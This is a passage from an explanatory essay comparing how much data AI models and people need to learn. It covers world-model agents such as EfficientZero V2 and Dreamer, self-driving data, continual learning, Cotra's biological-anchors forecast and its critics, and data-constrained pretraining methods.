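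Unlike most work, the games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Practising in imagination

GPT-6 Astra did well partly because it wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation and used them to plan its moves. In effect, it built a small world model, a simulator in which a system can try out actions without taking them for real. Reinforcement learning researchers have used learned world models for years to train systems with less real experience. The program plays a game for a while and trains a network to predict the result of each action. It then practises using those predictions, returns to the real game with a better strategy, and uses the new results to correct the network.

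EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, also uses its world model to look ahead before each move, and it revisits old games to learn more from them. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human score. DeepMind's earlier network was still far behind a professional gamer at Frostbite after 924 hours of play.

The program's scores varied widely around the median, and it beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games. In Demon Attack, a shooting game that rewards quick reactions, it scored 23,000 to the human's 2,000. In Private Eye, where a detective has to search a large map for clues and rewards are rare, it scored 100 to the human's 70,000 or so. It also scored below the human in Frostbite. People do well in such games partly because they can guess what objects are for, as Dubey and colleagues showed.

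DreamerV3 (Hafner and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. Collecting a diamond takes thousands of decisions in the right order. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), collected diamonds without playing the game. It learned a simulator from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only in that simulator. It outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data, and it kept most of its ability to predict the effects of actions when only 100 of the hours included a record of the keys and mouse movements. But 2,500 hours is eight hours a day for ten months, far longer than a beginner needs to find a diamond.

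Whether imagined practice counts as data depends on why we are counting. A company that wants a robot to learn from few real trials cares only about those trials and can use computation for the rest. Byrnes thinks a comparison with the brain has to include both. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 games with a real opponent and could simulate the rest, he writes, the 40 million would still be important for understanding how it learns. People also rehearse in their heads, but someone replaying a conversation takes in hardly anything new, so rehearsal uses up time they could spend gathering data. Another commenter suggested that the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes found this implausible.

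Learning to drive is the most popular example, and the comparison depends heavily on what is counted. Patel says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and that even if we add 16 years of everyday experience, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its system switched on, which at 30 miles an hour would take about 3,700 times as long. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which would take about 75 times as long, although Waymo also trains on billions of miles simulated in a world model. These figures measure driving rather than training data, and a driverless car has to drive better than a teenager with 20 hours' practice before a company can deploy it.

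The LessWrong essay attributes much of the difference to the limited size of the network a car's computer can run. Tesla's current hardware can hold about 32 billion parameters. The essay estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 4,700 times as many, and a smaller network needs more data to reach the same error. Byrnes accepts that teenagers have a head start from life but thinks the objection misses his point, which is that nobody can give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and reading, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He argues that somebody would have done this if it were possible, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The essay replies that the network might be too big for a car, and gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as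 a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is still hundreds of times longer than a teenager's lessons, so even this optimistic guess leaves a gap unless everyday experience accounts for the rest.

### Learning on the job

A new employee remembers what they learn from week to week and gets better over months. Continual learning is this ability to keep and build on what one learns during use, and critics of current models see it as the biggest difference between these models and people.

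Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a late 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said models resemble the first student because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model that excels in contests may fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

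Sutskever doubts that inherited skills explain the difference, since people also learn mathematics and programming well. He suspects that people learn in a better way, partly through a value function, a running sense of how well things are going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A teenager learning to drive, by contrast, can tell at once that a turn was clumsy. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he also said that anything they achieve can be achieved without them, only more slowly, so they can't be the whole difference he has in mind.

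Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, made a related complaint to Patel in October 2025. He said you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember, because each session starts from nothing. He compared a model's input to working memory and suggested that people turn the day's working memory into lasting knowledge while they sleep, a step for which models have no equivalent.

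Patel's own evidence comes from the industry that supplies training data. For each skill, he says, developers pay at least hundreds of experts to write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations. The advertised jobs include converting old documents into polished Word files. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice. He thinks this answers people who explain pretraining as catching up with evolution, since a model that has already caught up should not need 100 teachers to learn a new programming language.

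But developers may buy more examples than a model needs to learn a task, because the extra ones are still worth paying for. If one more round of examples makes a product slightly more reliable for millions of users, a company will buy it even if the first ten examples produced most of the improvement. The LessWrong essay makes the same point about pretraining, where fresh text has been cheap enough that developers had little reason to make models learn more from each page. To settle the question, someone would have to measure how a model's skill at a new job grows with each expert example and compare that with a trainee's progress. Patel's figures don't include that measurement.

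Letting a model keep notes can also make in-context learning last. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, did this with 72 videos about chess openings, without changing the model's parameters. Their system writes questions about each video and keeps the ones the model gets wrong. It then rewrites chapters of a textbook for the model to use, and accepts a change only if the model answers more of the questions correctly. To answer a new question, the model reads the table of contents and opens the relevant chapters.

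The system did better the more videos it had processed. Its accuracy on unseen questions was up to 91% higher than that of the same model without the book, and when the two played each other, the one with the book had the stronger position after the opening 69% of the time. In a second test, on software tutorials, it answered 49.7% of new questions correctly, 10.9 points more than the best rival method. Zhao and colleagues compared it with other programs, not with people who had watched the same videos, so the experiment doesn't show whether it learns as quickly as a person.

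Han and McClelland suggest that human learning may work somewhat like this, with one system that stores memories and another that retrieves them and reasons over them. But written notes leave out a lot. When GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own notes in the ARC games, its score fell by more than a third. Most people who solve these games finish within minutes. A model that works at a job for a year would have far more to write down, and much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to put into words.

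## Will the gap persist, and what would that mean for forecasts of human-level AI?

If people learn from so little data because the brain has a better learning algorithm, a machine with an equally good one could need far less computation to train than today's models. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020), one of the best-known forecasts of AI progress, includes an estimate of how much such a machine would need. Cotra compared the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%, with several quantities from biology.

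### The lifetime anchor

One of those quantities, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a brain performs between birth and its most productive age. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Cotra assumed that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second and reaches its peak after about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

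Cotra didn't expect developers to match the brain, so she set the median for this hypothesis a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. One reason was sample efficiency. A model that uses as much computation per second as a brain but needs a thousand lifetimes of data also needs a thousand times the computation to train. By Cotra's count, GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes of non-stop reading, OpenAI's program for the game Dota on 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar on 10,000. At the same reading rate as GPT-3, three tokens a second, 100 trillion tokens would be about 33,000 lifetimes. Cotra also allowed for what babies may inherit, and drew on a rough comparison in which human products took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. She admitted that the factor of a thousand was somewhat arbitrary.

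Even with this allowance, she gave the hypothesis a probability of only about 5%. It could be true if a model that used much less computation than a brain were enough, but that model would have to be more efficient than what evolution produced. It could also be true if developers trained a brain-sized model on far less data than the trends implied, but she knew of no plausible way to improve sample efficiency that quickly. She also thought that if so little computation were enough, some rich company would probably have done it already.

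She put most of the weight in her forecast on hypotheses in which larger models need more data, as existing networks did. The median estimates of training compute under these hypotheses ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long a model has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. In the case requiring the most compute, training has to produce the ability to learn quickly, and each practice episode lasts months or years. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her overall result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

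No model in 2020 could learn a complex new game within minutes, and Cotra counted this as evidence against the hypotheses that required less training compute. GPT-6 Astra can now do this with the ARC games, so at least this short-term kind of fast learning has turned out to be possible with a feasible amount of compute. Learning a job over several months is closer to what she had in mind for the high-compute case.

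The largest training runs now use close to 10^27 FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23, based on six operations per parameter per token, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites estimates that the computation available for a frontier training run has grown 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-3's figure would grow to about 7 × 10^26 in six years.

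### Is the brain a useful yardstick?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines*, rejects forecasting human-level AI from comparisons with the brain. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be informative. He thinks the same is true of computation, since the amount a machine needs depends on how much its designers know, which we can't plot on a graph. As an example of the mistake, he cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when supercomputers would match that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive.

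Yudkowsky is confident that a mind as capable as a person's could use less computation than a brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A fast chip can imitate many slow processors by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible.

If he is right, 10^24 FLOP is neither a minimum nor a maximum, and we can't use the lifetime anchor to predict when a better algorithm will arrive. The objection is weaker against Cotra's main estimates, which also rely on measurements of how much data neural networks need.

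Steven Byrnes accepts the brain as a guide but thinks Cotra drew the wrong lesson from it. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes (2021) supposes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that researchers don't yet understand and that is very different from today's neural networks. In that case, trends in how much data current networks need are not evidence about that algorithm. It also doesn't matter that rich companies haven't built such a system, because the algorithm hasn't been discovered. Once researchers understood it, he wrote, there would be more than a 25% chance that training could cost less than $10 million.

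Byrnes also expects the algorithm to need less computation on a chip than in a brain. For example, a brain might use thirty neurons wired in a loop to produce a steady rhythm. Simulating all thirty would take a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer could produce the same rhythm with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

By 2025 he had gone further, guessing that human-level AI would need only about one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, even to train from scratch. He also expected it to arrive suddenly, with the new approach going from seemingly irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years. A gaming GPU performs roughly 10^14 operations a second, so it would need about 300 years to perform Cotra's 10^24 operations. His guess can therefore be right only if the brain does far less useful computation than she assumed. He says his view is based mainly on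 his own estimate of that computation, more than on sample efficiency.

His strongest evidence is that the brain exists. A small genome encodes its design, and the brain can learn physics or run a company, though evolution prepared it for neither. This shows that a better learning algorithm is possible, but not that it is simple enough to find soon or would run efficiently on a chip.

The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency replies that most known ways to save data, including world models, repeated passes through a text and larger networks, require more computation. In another method, from Yang and colleagues (2025), a model learns to write new documents related to those in its training set, then trains on both. This gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given, but writing the documents also takes computation. The essay also describes an exception.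 Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid simulations, and it then learned from ordinary text about 1.5 times as fast.

The essay concludes that training human-level AI will probably take at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming GPU can supply. This conclusion is based on existing methods, so it doesn't rule out the undiscovered method Byrnes expects. It does suggest that incremental improvements in sample efficiency won't make it possible to train human-level AI with little computation.

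### Less computation does not mean less data

In his retrospective, Alexander asks why Cotra's forecast now looks too late. She estimated the growth of spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed about 30% a year, but the research group Epoch AI later estimated 200%, which means that the same result needs a third as much computation each year as it did the year before. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of Cotra's model, its estimate for human-level AI moved to 2030.

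Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Alexander's explanation is that methods improve faster on hard tasks because more easy gains remain there.

The 200% figure measures compute efficiency. A new design might process the same ten trillion tokens with a third of the arithmetic per token and still need just as much text. Other improvements do reduce the amount of text needed, but the figure doesn't separate the two kinds. Tripling compute efficiency every year for six years multiplies it by 729, but this doesn't show that models now learn from 729 times less data than in 2020.

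We can also use this figure to check the lifetime anchor, since Cotra's median of 10^27 FLOP assumed the algorithms of 2020. If methods have improved 729-fold, a run of 7 × 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or 500 times her median. The largest runs would have passed the median by about 2024, but the world economy is not growing at 30% a year. The check is rough, and her range was wide enough to allow for much larger requirements. But it suggests that she was right to doubt that methods like those of 2020 could produce transformative AI with a thousand lifetimes of computation.

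On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says it isn't clear that training has become much more sample-efficient. He thinks models have improved mostly because developers gave them more and better data. As evidence, he cites Epoch AI's finding that openly available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can train on a model's answers but can't copy hidden training methods that way, so they wouldn't catch up so fast if the methods mattered most. This evidence is indirect, because competitors can also discover the same methods or read about them. A direct test would train models on the same amount of text with older and newer methods and measure how much better the newer ones do.

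### Getting more from the same text

Developers have a growing reason to run that test. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites Epoch AI figures showing that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. At those rates, developers would have about a thousand times more computation in five years but only 16% more text.

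Kim and colleagues therefore asked how well a model could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens, which is about the number of words Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. The usual approach is to enlarge the model and repeat the text, but after a point the model starts memorising its examples and gets worse at predicting new text. The researchers limited this by using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

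The table shows how many times more text the usual approach would need to reach the same error.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Data saving |
|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.1 times |
| The same with an infinitely large model (projected) | 2.3 times |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters, averaged | 3.75 times |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models (projected) | 5.2 times |

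The often-quoted fivefold saving in data is therefore a projection, and the best system the researchers trained saved a little less than fourfold. Running many models at once takes a lot of computation, but a single small model that the researchers trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling. In March 2026 Q Labs reported a tenfold saving at 100 million tokens from its Slowrun project, which also uses more computation to reduce the data needed.

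In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain from hiding random input words while the model learns to predict the next word. Adding this to strong weight decay had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much text.

We can't multiply these savings. The 5.2 figure is already for infinitely large models, so multiplying it by the seven- or eightfold saving that the Chinchilla formula gives for size would count the benefit of size twice. Hiding words and averaging models both reduce the harm from memorisation, so their benefits may overlap too. Xu and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla formula fits poorly when text is scarce. In the formula, the penalty for having little text is the same for every model size, but in their experiments it grew with size. Making a model bigger therefore probably helps less than the formula implies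 when the model has only as much text as a person encounters.

It's unclear whether the savings would hold for frontier models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict roughly the same saving at larger scales. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are less optimistic about two common ways of stretching a dataset, repeating the text and paraphrasing it. They replace the amount of data in the Chinchilla formula with

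D + η × D′

where D is the fresh text, D′ is the repeated or paraphrased text, and η is the value of a reused token compared with a fresh one, from 0 to 1. In models with 14 to 600 million parameters, η fell as D′ grew, so the total benefit levelled off. It levelled off sooner in larger models. By their fitted constants, repetition can add at most about four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens for each parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters and the same ratio, the limit is about one and a half times. Kim and colleagues' methods go beyond repetition, so both results could be right, but neither group tested anything close to a frontier model.

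Even if the savings did carry over, most of the gap would remain. A fivefold saving would reduce ten trillion tokens to two trillion, which is still 10,000 times a person's 200 million words. Closing the whole gap would take about seven fivefold savings that didn't overlap. The start-up Flapping Airplanes is betting that new training methods can do much better. Smaller savings may be enough for particular skills, since models already learn much of English grammar from as many words as a child encounters.

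### When learning slowly is good enough

Patel explains that sample inefficiency can be acceptable in a model because a developer can train it once and use it in billions of sessions. A person who had to read all the public code on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, since a person can do only one job at a time and eventually retires.

Whether this pays for a particular job depends on how many people do it. If preparing a model costs a fixed amount and running it is cheaper than paying a person, the work needed to recover the investment is

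fixed cost / (yearly cost of a worker − yearly cost of running the model)

Suppose that expert examples and training for one occupation cost $100 million, and that replacing a worker saves $20,000 a year. Breaking even would take 5,000 worker-years of replaced labor. Replacing 100,000 workers would recover the cost in less than three weeks, but replacing 200 would take 25 years, and the work might have changed by then. Better sample efficiency would lower the fixed cost, so it matters most for rare jobs and jobs that change quickly.

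Some common jobs are also hard to automate because the data is slow to collect. Patel says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. As with driving, the person has a head start from everyday experience, but a robotics company still needs the data. Real robots can't practise a thousand times faster than real time, though a good enough simulator would help.

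Sample inefficiency would limit AI more in some fields of research than in others. A model can't learn from examples of a discovery nobody has made, but it can still practise if a computer can check its attempts. A model that needs thousands of attempts to learn something can make them easily in mathematics, but not in a field where each attempt is a clinical trial.

Patel expects many office jobs, including software engineering, to keep producing problems unlike anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in June 2026, when he was writing. He says AI developers plan to handle such jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Many experiments in AI research run entirely on computers and produce a score, which suits current models, though large training runs are slow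 and expensive. If the plan worked, it would supply the quick improvement that Cotra couldn't foresee in 2020. The 10^24 FLOP of her lifetime anchor cost roughly a million dollars at 2025 prices, so thousands of organisations could afford to use whatever method the researchers found.
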